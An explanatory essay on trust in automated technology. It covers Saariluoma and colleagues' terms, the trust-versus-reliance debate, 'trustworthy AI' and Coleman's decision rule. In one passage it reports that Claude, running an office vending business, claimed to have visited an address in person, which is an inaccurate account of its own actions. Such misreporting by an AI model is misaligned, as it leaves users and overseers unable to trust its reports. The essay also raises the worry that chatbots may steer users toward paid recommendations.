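# Techno-trust and rational trust in automated technology: what the distinction means and what it asks of designers

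## What techno-trust and rational trust mean

Techno-trust is trust whose object is a technology, such as an aircraft, a bicycle or a ship that steers itself. Rational trust is trust that a person holds for reasons they could state, test and reject. Saariluoma, Karvonen and Rousi (2019) set out the two terms together in *Techno-Trust and Rational Trust in Technology*. The subject has become more important with automation, because people who follow route planners, sit in cars that brake for themselves or ask chatbots for advice have to decide how far to depend on machines that few of them could inspect. Some may also come to see the machine as honest or well-meaning, which raises the older question of whether people who trust a machine credit it with qualities that only persons have.

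Saariluoma and Rousi were at the University of Jyväskylä and Karvonen was at the VTT Technical Research Center, both in Finland. They work on human-technology interaction, and they presented the paper in Espoo in 2018 at a conference on designing automation for working life. Their main example is the autonomous ship, whose development they expect to be short of money if people do not trust it. The argument is conceptual and does not draw on an experiment or survey of their own. Few later works cite the paper, and Rousi co-wrote one of them. The two terms are therefore useful only if they help sort evidence that other researchers gathered, mostly without using them.

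### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on someone or something when the outcome is uncertain and one could be harmed. For example, a driver in an unfamiliar town trusts a navigation app if she is willing to follow it even though she might arrive late or meet a road too narrow for the car. Psychologists mostly define trust in similar terms, as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, according to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026).

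Reliance is acting on the assumption that something will work, whatever one feels about it. A driver with no map may follow an app that they expect to go wrong. Devitt (2018) describes the same pattern online, where people keep using services even though they know companies may share their data. Everett and colleagues point to research showing the reverse, in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of how many people trust something.

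Trustworthiness means deserving trust. Actual trustworthiness depends on the system itself, in this case on how often the app's routes through this town are correct. Perceived trustworthiness is how trustworthy people judge the system to be, and the driver may base that judgment on a clear map or a confident voice. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *What is trust in technology?* points out that a technology can work flawlessly and still not be trusted by the public. A deeply flawed technology can also spread across the world because people misplace their trust in it.

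Trust is calibrated when it matches how trustworthy the system is; *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) also uses the word "warranted". A driver with calibrated trust follows the navigation app through the well-mapped centre but watches the signs near a new junction. Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, such as driving into a street that closed last week. Underreliance is rejecting it when it is right, such as ignoring a sound detour and sitting in traffic. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct, as when the driver sees a "road closed" sign and still believes the app. The driver also provides human oversight, which means watching an automated system and being able to correct or stop it. Oversight depends on calibration, because a driver who trusts the app completely has little reason to look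 at the signs.

So more trust is not always better. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) treats the survey answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. That seems a sensible rule of thumb for the facial recognition systems in the survey, but complete trust in a pocket calculator is well placed. A questionnaire score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because that also depends on the system.

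### The machine and the people behind it

Saariluoma and colleagues define techno-trust broadly, so that trusting aviation technology means trusting the pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers as well as the aircraft. They include people because explaining what people do differs from explaining what machines do. A machine is a causal system whose behaviour follows from its internal state, its history and the events just before. People act on intentions, so one explains their conduct by the goals and motives that guide them towards a future state. A bicycle is untrustworthy if it keeps breaking down, and no one has to consider motives to judge that. When someone uses a drone to smuggle drugs, the drone may fly perfectly, and the objection is to the people who sent it.

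Autonomous ships make this distinction harder to see. They can choose their own routes, vary their targets within given parameters and learn, all in surroundings that neither their designers nor their users control. The authors acknowledge that such a ship may seem to have intentions, or even intuition. But they argue that any "intentions" come from people, because designers and programmers wrote the algorithms and determined what the data mean. They conclude that one could in principle predict any machine's behaviour to the smallest detail.

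In practice, nobody can make such a prediction for a complex system that learns from data while its surroundings change. The paper's example of a chess machine that is useless for planning a great painting is also dated, because general-purpose AI models now write, program and make pictures. The causal claim holds anyway, since a system with many skills is still a causal system. Someone deciding whether to board the ship can use the claim mainly as a guide to judging the machine itself, by looking for test results and failure records, where available, rather than motives.

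People appear to consider both the machine and its makers. Schmitz and Braun (2025), in *Trust your MUM*, interviewed 21 potential operators of an autonomous underwater vessel. The interviewees wanted back-up propulsion and navigation, and a manufacturer with a good reputation. One asked that the design team be available for service at any hour. Schmitz and Braun acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative. An earlier study, *Do We Trust the Technology?*, likewise found that trust in people and trust in the technology each helped predict what users intended to do, even where the technology had taken over all the human contact.

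The people behind a machine have become harder to see. Rousi, Piispanen and Boutellier (2024), in *I Trust You Dr. Researcher, but not the Company*, use the example of a lift. Several decades ago, passengers trusted its physical mechanics. Today a lift may have cameras and connect to data services, and its passengers depend on programmers and firms they will never meet.

### Asking why one trusts

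For Saariluoma and colleagues, rational trust begins when someone asks why they trust a thing and looks for evidence. Until then the trust is intuitive, based on what feels right rather than on tested reasons. They use cigarettes to show how this feeling can mislead. Smokers feel good about cigarettes because smoking is pleasant, may be relaxing and brings people together, while the illness it can cause is not part of their present experience. A doctor who has to remove parts of patients' throats every week may see cigarettes quite differently. Saariluoma and colleagues also cite asbestos, paints and glues, which people have chosen on intuition without knowing important details about them.

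The authors use the cigarette as an illustration and cite no study of smokers. They remark that the health facts often fail to become real in smokers' minds, so a person can know the facts and still trust the feeling. Rational trust therefore takes more than having information. The trust has to rest on the information and change when the information does.

The authors count empirical observations and other methodically established facts as evidence. They want information beyond what the developers or owners supply, and they break action with technology into five parts to show where to look for it. They also write that trust becomes more rational as the data grow, but this cannot be quite right as stated, because the throat surgeon has more data than the smoker and trusts the cigarette less. It would be more accurate to say that more data can make a person's attitude more rational, whether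 the result is trust or distrust.

In their aircraft example, they argue that people have substantial reason to trust aircraft because long research and development have made flying one of the safest forms of transport. But a passenger may not be aware of those reasons. Someone who boards because the cabin feels solid trusts intuitively, even if an engineer could give good grounds for that trust. The passenger's trust may still be well calibrated. Conversely, a careful person may weigh honest test results and still trust a system too much because it has an undiscovered fault, even though that trust is rational.

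Users can also do only so much testing themselves. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) says the purpose of technology is to let people do things they no longer need to know how to do themselves. Most users therefore have to base rational trust on accident statistics, inspection certificates and other people's test reports. This evidence is only as reliable as the inspectors and testers, so users still have to trust people.

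### How the two terms fit together

Techno-trust is defined by what a person trusts, and rational trust by the grounds for trusting, so the same trust can be both. An engineer who trusts a brake after testing it has rational techno-trust, while the smoker's techno-trust is intuitive, which is the opposite of rational. Rational trust can also be placed in a person. Saariluoma and colleagues mention the surgeon, whose training and past cases justify the patient's trust.

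Other writers use related terms in ways that can confuse readers. Everett and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, which is inferred from evidence of what a person or thing can do, from affective trust, which is an emotional response. Rousi and colleagues recast the 2019 discussion as "rational trust versus irrational trust" and connect the irrational kind with brand, appearance and familiarity. "Irrational" is harsher than "intuitive", since an untested hunch may be sound. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute uses "rational trust" for a deliberate calculation of the costs and benefits of using a technology. Someone could make that calculation and decide to use a cheap tool that often fails, relying on it without trusting it much.

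In daily life the two kinds of grounds overlap. Rannisto and Vainionpää (2025), in *Trust‐Affording Action*, studied how Finnish citizens dealt with a Covid-19 tracing app and with the algorithmic services of the national social insurance institution. They describe trust as shifting between a quiet, habitual form and an active, deliberate one, with uncertainty prompting people to reason. This fits the 2019 paper, in which a person also moves from intuitive to rational trust by asking a question. Some cases are still borderline. A pilot who checked an instrument's record years ago and now uses it out of habit still trusts it rationally, provided the pilot could state the reasons and would reconsider if they no longer held.

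### Performance and goodwill

Saariluoma and colleagues write that techno-trust concerns what technical artefacts can do, and they attribute intentions, good or bad, only to people. They do not draw the contrast many readers will bring to the subject, between performance trust and moral trust. Performance trust is trust that a system is able and reliable, while moral trust is trust that it is honest, well-meaning or committed to doing right.

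The contrast comes from psychology. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe a questionnaire about robots and other agents that they began developing in 2017. They drew on automation research, which dealt with capacity, and psychological research, which dealt with moral and personal qualities. *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, April 2019) still used "capacity trust" for what later versions call "performance trust". The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the words that respondents judge, including "predictable" and "skilled" for performance trust and "sincere" and "principled" for moral trust.

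People who place moral trust in a machine often anthropomorphize it, which means they attribute human qualities such as feelings or intentions to it. Moral trust describes people's attitudes, so the machine need not have any morals. Everett and colleagues stress that this trust depends on whether people treat the machine as a moral agent. Some philosophers reply that people can only rely on a thing without motives, not trust it.

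Three questions then describe any case: what does the person trust, on what grounds, and for which qualities?

| What the person trusts, and for which qualities | Intuitive grounds | Rational grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A machine, for its performance | A driver follows a navigation app because its voice sounds sure. | An operator trusts an underwater vessel because it has passed many randomised test scenarios, the proof that an interviewee of Schmitz and Braun had in mind. |
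| A machine, for its moral qualities | A user takes a chatbot to be sincere because its replies are warm. | A user calls a chatbot honest because its answers stayed accurate in repeated checks, even where flattery would have pleased more. |
| The people behind it, for their performance | A buyer assumes that a maker is competent because the brand is familiar. | A buyer picks a supplier whose parts have worked for years in other vessels. |
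| The people behind it, for their moral qualities | A resident believes a company's promise about data because the salesperson was friendly. | A resident believes the promise after looking into the company, as interviewees of Rousi and colleagues said they would. |

The example of the resident who looks into the company comes from an interview study of 20 people who had tried an anonymised video system for assisted living at home. Rousi and colleagues asked whether they would trust a company that promised to send no data from the device. Twelve said yes and eight said no. Of the twelve explanations for a yes, five were based on background research or knowledge of the company and three on its reputation, and the researchers count this as a form of rational trust. The question was hypothetical, and one interviewee's idea of research included hearing stories from other people, so the answers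 are weak evidence of how anyone would behave. But they do show people giving grounds for moral trust, and an outsider can investigate whether a company keeps its word.

The honest chatbot is the hardest case in the table. Repeated checks support a prediction that its answers will be accurate, but the same record would be equally good evidence of performance. People disagree about whether a machine has any honesty, beyond accurate output, for the checks to reveal.

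## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

The disagreement over the honest chatbot is part of a wider philosophical dispute about whether people can trust machines or only rely on them. Writers often treat three questions as one: what trust is, whether people can trust any machine in that sense, and whether the word misleads people when officials and companies apply it to machines. The answer to one does not always settle the others. For example, someone may think that climbers really do trust their ropes and still object when a government calls a credit-scoring program trustworthy.

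### The argument for mere reliance

Most philosophers of trust start from trust between people and treat it as reliance plus something more. The case against trusting machines then runs as follows:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect something more, such as goodwill or a commitment.
2. When that expectation fails, it makes sense to feel betrayed. When mere reliance fails, it makes sense only to feel disappointed.
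3. Only something with motives, feelings or obligations can show goodwill, keep a commitment or betray anyone.
4. Machines have no motives, feelings or obligations.
5. So people can rely on machines but cannot properly trust them.

The best-known example for the first two steps comes from a 1986 article by Annette Baier, which Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) quote in *Honesty and Its Limits*. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down. They relied on a person without trusting him, and the reason was their attitude towards him, not the kind of thing he was.

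Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. For Baier and Karen Jones it is goodwill. Jones adds that the trusted person should be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on her. In 1996 she concluded that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery", and *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) treats this line as one source of the distinction. For Katherine Hawley, trust adds a belief about commitment. To trust a colleague to bring lunch is to believe that she has a commitment to bring it and to rely on her to meet it. If she never offered, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Goodwill seems to require feelings, but a commitment may not, since an airline can owe its passengers a refund without feeling anything for them. The choice between the two views therefore affects what could be trusted.

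As Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) stress in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, it does not follow that machines are untrustworthy. It makes sense to ask whether a person is untrustworthy, since a person who means harm is. On the argument above, asking this about a machine is a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

The step about betrayal is weaker than it looks. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, gives the example of a teacher who trusted a student to come to an online meeting. When the student doesn't appear, the teacher feels slightly annoyed, but "betrayed" would be far too strong. A violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that failures of trust all involve a sudden reversal of something the person had counted on, which machines can cause as well as people. A defender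 of the argument could reply that the teacher's annoyance is a mild form of blame, and that it makes no sense to blame a bow. That reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend on blame instead of betrayal.

### Ryan's comparison of three kinds of trust

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument, sorting theories of trust into three groups. On the rational account, trusting means weighing the pros and cons and predicting what the trusted party will do, whatever their motives. On the affective account, it means counting on their goodwill. The normative account concerns what they ought to do, and it requires them to be committed to the relationship and open to blame. Ryan then checks AI against the components of each account.

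| Component of trust | Rational account | Affective account | Normative account | Does AI qualify, in Ryan's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the other will do the thing | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes |
| Belief that the other is competent | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes, where the technology is good enough |
| Vulnerability to what the other does | Needed | Needed | Needed | Yes |
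| Possibility of betrayal | Not needed | Needed | Needed | No |
| Motive | Does not matter | Goodwill | Normative commitment | No |

Ryan has little trouble with the first three components, which are confidence, competence and vulnerability. Surveys at the time found that many people feared AI, but people once lacked confidence in trains and telephones too. A machine's competence is a matter of engineering, and anyone who rides in a self-driving car is vulnerable to it.

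Ryan thinks AI cannot be trusted because it cannot betray anyone. A broken lift disappoints its users without betraying them, as does a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. Ryan also discusses a thought experiment by Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car whose robot chauffeur refuses to drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits that calling this betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's programming left it no other choice.

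Ryan argues that AI also lacks the motive that trust requires. It cannot care that someone is counting on it, since nothing matters to it, and it cannot answer for what it does. Some philosophers reply that learning systems act too independently for anyone to hold their makers responsible. Ryan thinks this makes it more important to hold the makers responsible. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to use the car's autonomy as an excuse.

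That leaves the rational account, which AI fully satisfies, but Ryan denies that this account describes trust. Ryan cites Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats women on the staff well only out of fear of legal sanctions. The women can predict the good treatment and rely on it, so on the rational account they trust the employer, though few people would say that they do. Ryan also borrows Onora O'Neill's point that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may still differ over whether to trust that person. Former enemies who sign a peace treaty, for example, trust each other even though the record alone would not support it. Ryan concludes that the rational account describes reliance.

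The employer example shows convincingly that trust in people depends on their motives. It does not settle the disputed question of whether trust must concern motives even where there are none. In the dog example, a lack of goodwill cannot be Ryan's reason for denying trust, since many dogs are fond of their owners. The requirement must instead be moral responsibility, which is a demanding condition for trust. Freiman mentions other writers who offer guide dogs as a counterexample, and it would be odd to tell a blind person that they merely rely on their dog.

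### What would be left of rational trust in technology

If Ryan is right, "rational trust in technology" is strictly a misnomer when the technology is a machine, but the idea needs little change. Ryan's "rational account" is a theory of what trust is, while rational trust in the sense of Saariluoma and colleagues (2019) concerns the grounds for it. A patient can have tested reasons for believing in a surgeon's goodwill, and that trust would be rational in Saariluoma's sense and affective in Ryan's. For an aircraft, the term would be "well-founded reliance", based on the same test results and accident records as before.

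Techno-trust would split in two: passengers could trust the pilots and technicians and would only rely on the aircraft.

Speaking only of reliance would lose a distinction, though. A terrified passenger with no other way to travel relies on the plane as much as a calm one does, but only the calm one has the willingness that psychologists call "trust". Ryan's list covers part of this willingness under "confidence", but that means Ryan's reliance already includes an attitude. Whatever this willingness is called, researchers can measure it and ask whether it fits the evidence. Formal models address the separate question of when the odds and the stakes justify relying on a system.

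### Accounts of trust that leave room for machines

Mark Coeckelbergh agrees that machines do not meet the usual criteria for trust. But a robot can appear to people as something like another person, and he calls what they then feel "quasi trust" or "virtual trust". As Ryan reports this view, only the person's beliefs matter, not the machine's real capacities. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced. The two positions are compatible, because Coeckelbergh describes what people do, which leaves open whether they are right to do it. People may really trust a robot that gives them no good reason to, just as a victim really trusts a swindler who does not deserve it.

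C. Thi Nguyen goes further and changes the definition. Viehoff explains that, on Nguyen's account, to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. People who trust something accept straight away that it will perform, and they tend to push aside doubts. Climbers can trust a rope in this way, and nearly everyone trusts the ground. People would get little done if they had to keep checking everything they depend on, so they stop checking some things and act as if those things were part of themselves. To distrust something is to keep questioning whether it will perform, even while relying on it.

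The definition has awkward results. Kant's neighbours would count as trusting Kant once they stopped checking whether he was on time. An operator whose job is to watch an automated system could not trust it while doing the job properly. Viehoff mentions a similar worry from Emma Gordon, who describes cases where people seem to trust someone they are monitoring.

Nguyen's account also seems to conflict with rational trust, which begins when a person asks why they trust something. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò suggest a way to combine the two. They call it "simple trust" when a doctor relies on a medical AI system without seeking further information about what it can do. As Zanotti and colleagues explain, simple trust becomes "reflective trust" when the doctor also believes that this trust is appropriate. If that belief rests on earlier tests, the result is close to the rational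 trust of the 2019 paper, because the doctor asked why they should trust the system and stopped asking after getting a good answer. The belief could also be a hunch, so reflective trust is not always rational.

The doctor should also know when to start questioning again. *Contextual Trust*, an undergraduate thesis (Kearns, 2022), adds this point to Nguyen's account. A friend of Kearns who had got his driving licence in a quiet suburb borrowed Kearns's car and drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Afterwards Kearns still trusted him to drive alone in the suburb but not in the city. A person can use evidence to set limits of this kind on an unquestioning attitude.

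Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp offer a different defence of trustworthy machines, based on function. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. An artefact gets some functions from its design and others from its history, when what it did in the past explains why it is still around. Each function brings norms about what the artefact should do, and these serve as its obligations. A smoke alarm, for example, should go off when there is smoke, and a good one is disposed to do so.

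Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations of the kind trust requires. This is reasonable, because "the alarm should go off" does not mean the same as "you should keep your promise". An alarm that fails has malfunctioned but wronged nobody. Still, the account gives a clear standard for judging artefacts and explains why a faulty alarm seems worse than a stone that fails to detect smoke. It suits an alarm better than a general-purpose chatbot, whose function is much harder to state.

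Alvarado argues in *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* that the main purpose of AI is to expand what people can know, so if AI deserves any trust, it is epistemic trust, the kind people give to a source purely as a provider of information. On this view, people would be confused to trust a diagnostic program the way they trust a doctor to care, or even the way they trust a drug. Alvarado leaves open whether AI has earned epistemic trust. The account fits a program that reads scans, but it fits badly where the system acts. Passengers on a ship that steers itself need it to avoid the rocks, and it may give them no information at all.

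These replies show that trust can be clearly defined in a way that includes machines. They do not show that machines have goodwill, but their arguments do not require it. Ryan could accept most of what they describe and call it reliance rather than trust.

### The 2019 paper's premises about machines

The other half of the argument is about machines. Saariluoma and colleagues held that machines have no intentions of their own, stay within domains that people define, and are predictable in principle. Ryan wrote only about narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and in 2020 called general AI speculative. General-purpose models are now in everyday use, so each premise needs to be re-examined.

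The 2019 paper traced any apparent intentions of a machine to its designers. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, answers a similar argument, that a language model is "just" predicting the next word. Scientists can describe any complex information-processing system at several levels. A full account of a model's calculations therefore does not show that the model wants nothing, just as a full account of a person's neurons would not show that about the person. The appeal to designers is also weak because nobody writes out the rules by which a language model answers a question, since they form in training. And a goal that came from someone else can still be one's own, as when children take on goals from their parents.

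Shevlin's positive case for thinking that models have intentions rests on a difference between "deep" and "shallow" mental concepts. Nausea and pain are deep, since they depend on particular bodily or brain mechanisms that a language model almost certainly lacks. Belief and desire are shallower, and people ascribe them mostly from stable patterns of behaviour. For example, someone who buys a lottery ticket every week presumably wants to win. If such patterns are enough, models that pursue goals across many settings may have something like beliefs, desires and intentions, and Shevlin calls them "minimal cognitive agents".

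Some theories of mind set stricter conditions for belief. On one of them, believing something includes finding contrary evidence unpleasant, and Shevlin doubts that language models meet that condition. Shevlin also leaves aside whether models are conscious and whether their states are really about anything. So the premise that machines have no intentions is now contested for a thin sense of "intention". The premise that they have no goodwill is much easier to defend, because goodwill on Jones's account involves feeling. Shevlin grants that minimal agency may not support the demanding kinds of trust suited to full moral agents.

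The premise about predefined domains has held up worst. Shevlin contrasts a chess computer, whose "beliefs" concern only the game, with language models, whose belief-like states cover almost every subject people can put into words. A harbour pilot system may still stay within its domain, but a general-purpose model does so only if someone restricts its use. This matters for rational trust because a good record in one area is weaker evidence about performance in another. In 2025, for example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine business in the company's offices. Claude's fluent conversation gave no sign that it would manage the accounts badly, claim to have visited an address in person, and plan to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

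Machines are still predictable in principle, but this does little to show that they cannot be trusted. If brains are physical systems, people may be predictable in principle too, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot be trusted. Shevlin notes that users who want to know what an assistant will say do well to think of it as a helpful agent with goals. The best everyday predictions therefore come from the language that Saariluoma and colleagues wanted to reserve for people. Complete prediction would also leave no room for trust. Ryan cites O'Neill's remark that trust becomes redundant when outcomes are guaranteed.

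In recent work on honesty, Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them real reasons to trust the agent to cooperate with them, so saying only true things is not enough. In one of their examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She truthfully replies that he has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Mary's answer would pass repeated checks for accuracy, so checks on a chatbot would also have to look for what it leaves out and whether its answers serve the purpose of the conversation.

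That purpose depends on the speaker's role. A lawyer can keep quiet in court about facts that hurt a client and still be honest, while a friend who held back in the same way might not be. People use chatbots as friends, therapists, research assistants and legal advisers, sometimes within one conversation, so it is often unclear which standard applies.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also think that honesty requires trust in the full sense, so the word applies only to things it is appropriate to treat as persons. They take no position on whether an AI system could ever be one. They use the point against a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions, has no agency, and is supposed to be safe because it is honest. If the system is only a tool, they argue, the safety case should be about its reliability. Anthropic writes about Claude much as one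 would about a person, so its talk of honesty is at least consistent, whether or not that attitude is correct. The objection to Bengio is partly about words, since a predictor that reports its probabilities accurately would be useful whether we called it honest or reliable. But the choice of word affects what to test, because reliability concerns only a tool's outputs, while calling a system honest also makes a claim about why it gives them.

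### "Trustworthy AI" and the objections to it

Much of the argument over words concerns the phrase "trustworthy AI". In 2019, the European Commission's advisory High-Level Expert Group on AI published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which helped to inspire the EU's AI Act. The group wanted trustworthiness to cover the people and organisations behind AI, the wider social and technical systems around it, and the technology itself. Ryan accepts that people and organisations can be trustworthy but denies that the technology can be.

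The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the group, was one of the sharpest critics. He called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, in his view, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called it "a marketing narrative invented by industry", though he granted that the initiative was the best platform in the world for the next phase of discussion. Freiman separates the two charges, and they do need separate answers, because the phrase could be conceptually sound and still serve as advertising, or be confused even if everyone uses it in good faith.

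Ryan proposes saying "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". But a system can reliably do something wrong, such as a hiring program that turns down older applicants every time. For this reason, Zanotti and colleagues want to keep "trustworthy AI" as a term for the ethical side of how people design and use these systems. They treat trust in AI and trust between people as distinct notions with a shared core. One could also hold builders to the standard of trustworthiness while discouraging users from trusting the systems, and in 2025 Zanotti defended AI that is trustworthy but not trusted. This is close to ordinary practice in aviation, where a maker should build an autopilot that deserves trust and the pilots should watch it anyway.

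Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object to the EU framework for a different reason. They say it treats trust as something that engineers can build in and auditors can certify, when trust is a relationship that people form over time. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships with others make someone a person, and they ask developers to work with communities over the long term. An explanation of a program's output may satisfy a regulator but mean nothing to the person the output affects. People with a history of surveillance or discrimination may also have good reason to distrust a system that meets every formal requirement. This is a fair criticism of relying on certificates alone. It is less convincing as an argument that trustworthiness cannot be a property of a system, because a program's error rate for a group of people does not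 depend on how they feel about the program.

Several critics say that the real object of trust is the organisation behind the machine. Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, separates interpersonal trust, which friends have in each other's intentions, from social trust, which lets strangers deal with each other because laws and technology make behaviour predictable. Asking a friend to deliver a parcel takes interpersonal trust, while paying the post office to do it takes social trust. Schneier expects people to confuse the two with AI by treating a service as a friend, and he expects companies to exploit the mistake. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it is the best deal or because the hotel paid the chatbot's maker, and a friendly conversation makes it harder to tell which. Schneier therefore wants laws that bind the companies, including a duty to act in their users' interests like the one doctors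 and lawyers have.

Schneier uses "social trust" to mean "reliability and predictability", which is almost exactly what Ryan refuses to call trust. Yet both want to hold companies responsible for their machines, so the word seems to matter less here than the rules. But trusting the company cannot replace evidence about the machine, because an honest company can release a system with faults it has not found.

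Viehoff treats the choice of whether to apply the word "trust" to machines as partly practical, like astronomers' 2006 decision to define "planet" in a way that left out Pluto. A good concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, account for the emotions that follow when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff compares accounts limited to agents with accounts that include machines and finds neither clearly better, provided that everyone knows which concept they are using.

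Ryan worries that people who call a machine trustworthy in the thin sense may then expect goodwill from it, or blame it instead of its maker. Viehoff accepts this risk but sees a larger one in denying that machines can be trusted. If people cannot trust a machine, they cannot distrust it either, and can only decline to rely on it. Someone whose bank or employer imposes a system may not have that choice. Viehoff thinks such people need the language of distrust to express anger and demand answers. He leans towards a moderate account that Philip Nickel proposed for medical AI. On that account, to trust a diagnostic system is to give it discretion over something valuable and expect it to serve its purpose, and the designer is to blame if it fails.

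Ryan could reply that people should direct their anger at the bank, which they can distrust in the full sense. That would cover most complaints, since only the bank can withdraw the system or pay compensation. But consider a nurse who has to use a program, believes the hospital means well, and still checks every result because the program has been wrong before. "Distrust" is the natural word for the nurse's attitude, and it implies nothing about the program's motives. Viehoff admits that the balance of risks depends partly on what people infer from these words, which is a matter for experiments.

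## When is trust in a machine rational? Formal models

The nurse who checks every result has weighed how often the program is wrong, what a mistake would do to a patient and how long checking takes. Formal models put numbers on such judgments. The numbers are the same whether one calls depending on the program trust or, as Ryan would, reliance.

### Coleman's rule

The best-known rule comes from the sociologist James Coleman. Coleman, in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), made the decision to trust depend on what a person can expect to gain and lose by it. Let p be the chance that the other party performs, G what the person gains if so, and L what they lose if not. On average, trusting brings pG − (1 − p)L. Declining brings nothing, so trusting is the better choice when

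pG > (1 − p)L

Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives the usual form of the rule:

p/(1 − p) > L/G

The left-hand side is the odds of success. A translation app that is right 95 times in 100 has odds of 19 to 1. Those odds are good enough for a menu, where a mistake means a disappointing meal, but not for the dose on a medicine bottle if a mistake would be a hundred times as bad as a correct reading is good. Gain and loss are both measured against what the person would do otherwise, so the app is worth more to a traveller who has no pharmacist to ask.

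The rule also needs a definition of "success". *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that trust in an AI system is always trust that it will keep to some "contract", a particular thing people expect of it. Each contract has its own p, so a bank may have good grounds to trust a credit-scoring program to be accurate overall but none to trust it to treat ethnic groups alike.

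### Adding the option of checking

Coleman's rule offers two options, but people who use a machine often have a third, which is to look over the output before acting on it. Suppose a check costs c and catches a share d of the errors. The average results are then:

- without checking: pG − (1 − p)L
- with checking: pG − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c

Take an invented case in which a small firm uses a program to fill in customs forms. A correct form gains the firm 10 euros of a clerk's time, and an error that nobody notices costs 400 euros in fines and delays. The clerk can check a form for 5 euros and finds 90% of the errors. A form with a caught error goes in the bin and is worth zero. With these figures, using the program unchecked brings

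10p − 400(1 − p) = 410p − 400

and using it with checks brings

10p − 40(1 − p) − 5 = 50p − 45

Checked use breaks even at p = 0.90, so the firm should not use the program at any lower p. Unchecked use is better than checked use when 410p − 400 exceeds 50p − 45, which means p must be above 355/360, or about 0.986. Equivalently, a check prevents an average loss of 360 euros times the error rate, so it is worth its 5 euros as long as more than one form in 72 is wrong.

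| Share of forms correct (p) | Average result unchecked, in euros | Average result with checks, in euros | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −51.50 | −2.50 | Do not use |
| 0.95 | −10.50 | 2.50 | Use with checks |
| 0.98 | 1.80 | 4.00 | Use with checks |
| 0.99 | 5.90 | 4.50 | Use unchecked |

Coleman's original rule would set a single threshold of 400/410, or about 0.976. A user who followed it would reject the program at 0.95, where it is worth using with checks, and accept it unchecked at 0.98, where checking is still worthwhile.

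Paying someone to check the program's output is worthwhile only if that person catches most of the errors. If the clerk caught only half of them, checking would never be the best choice. The firm should then avoid the program when p is below about 0.976 and use it unchecked when p is above that.

### How many trials it takes

The firm does not know p and has to estimate it, for example by running the program on forms whose correct answers it already has. If the program's true success rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is p multiplied by itself n times. At the upper threshold p is 71/72. The firm can be 95% confident of having passed that threshold once a program no better than the threshold would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run:

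(71/72)ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln(71/72) ≈ 214.2

That makes 215 trials without a failure for the upper threshold, or 340 trials if one fails. The lower threshold of 0.90 takes only 29 trials without a failure. If the testers have no answer key and can only use the clerk's check, which misses a tenth of the errors, the upper threshold takes 239 trials with no detected failure, because some failures will look like successes.

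These figures support the claim by Saariluoma and colleagues that trust becomes more rational as data about a technology grow. After 29 clean trials the firm has good reason to use the program with checks, and after 215 it has good reason to stop checking. But the calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, that the firm sees all the results, and that the program works the same way during a trial as afterwards. If any of these assumptions is false, the extra data may make the firm more confident without making it more likely to be right.

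### When more data does not help

Kearns's friend, who learned to drive in a suburb and then had to drive in San Francisco, is an example of trials that did not resemble real use. According to Jacovi and colleagues, test data avoid this problem only if they represent the cases that will come up, those cases have not changed much since testing, and the measure of success matches the contract. A program that sorts medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on ones with rare features. A thousand more tests on common samples would measure its accuracy on those samples more precisely but leave its accuracy on rare ones as uncertain as before.

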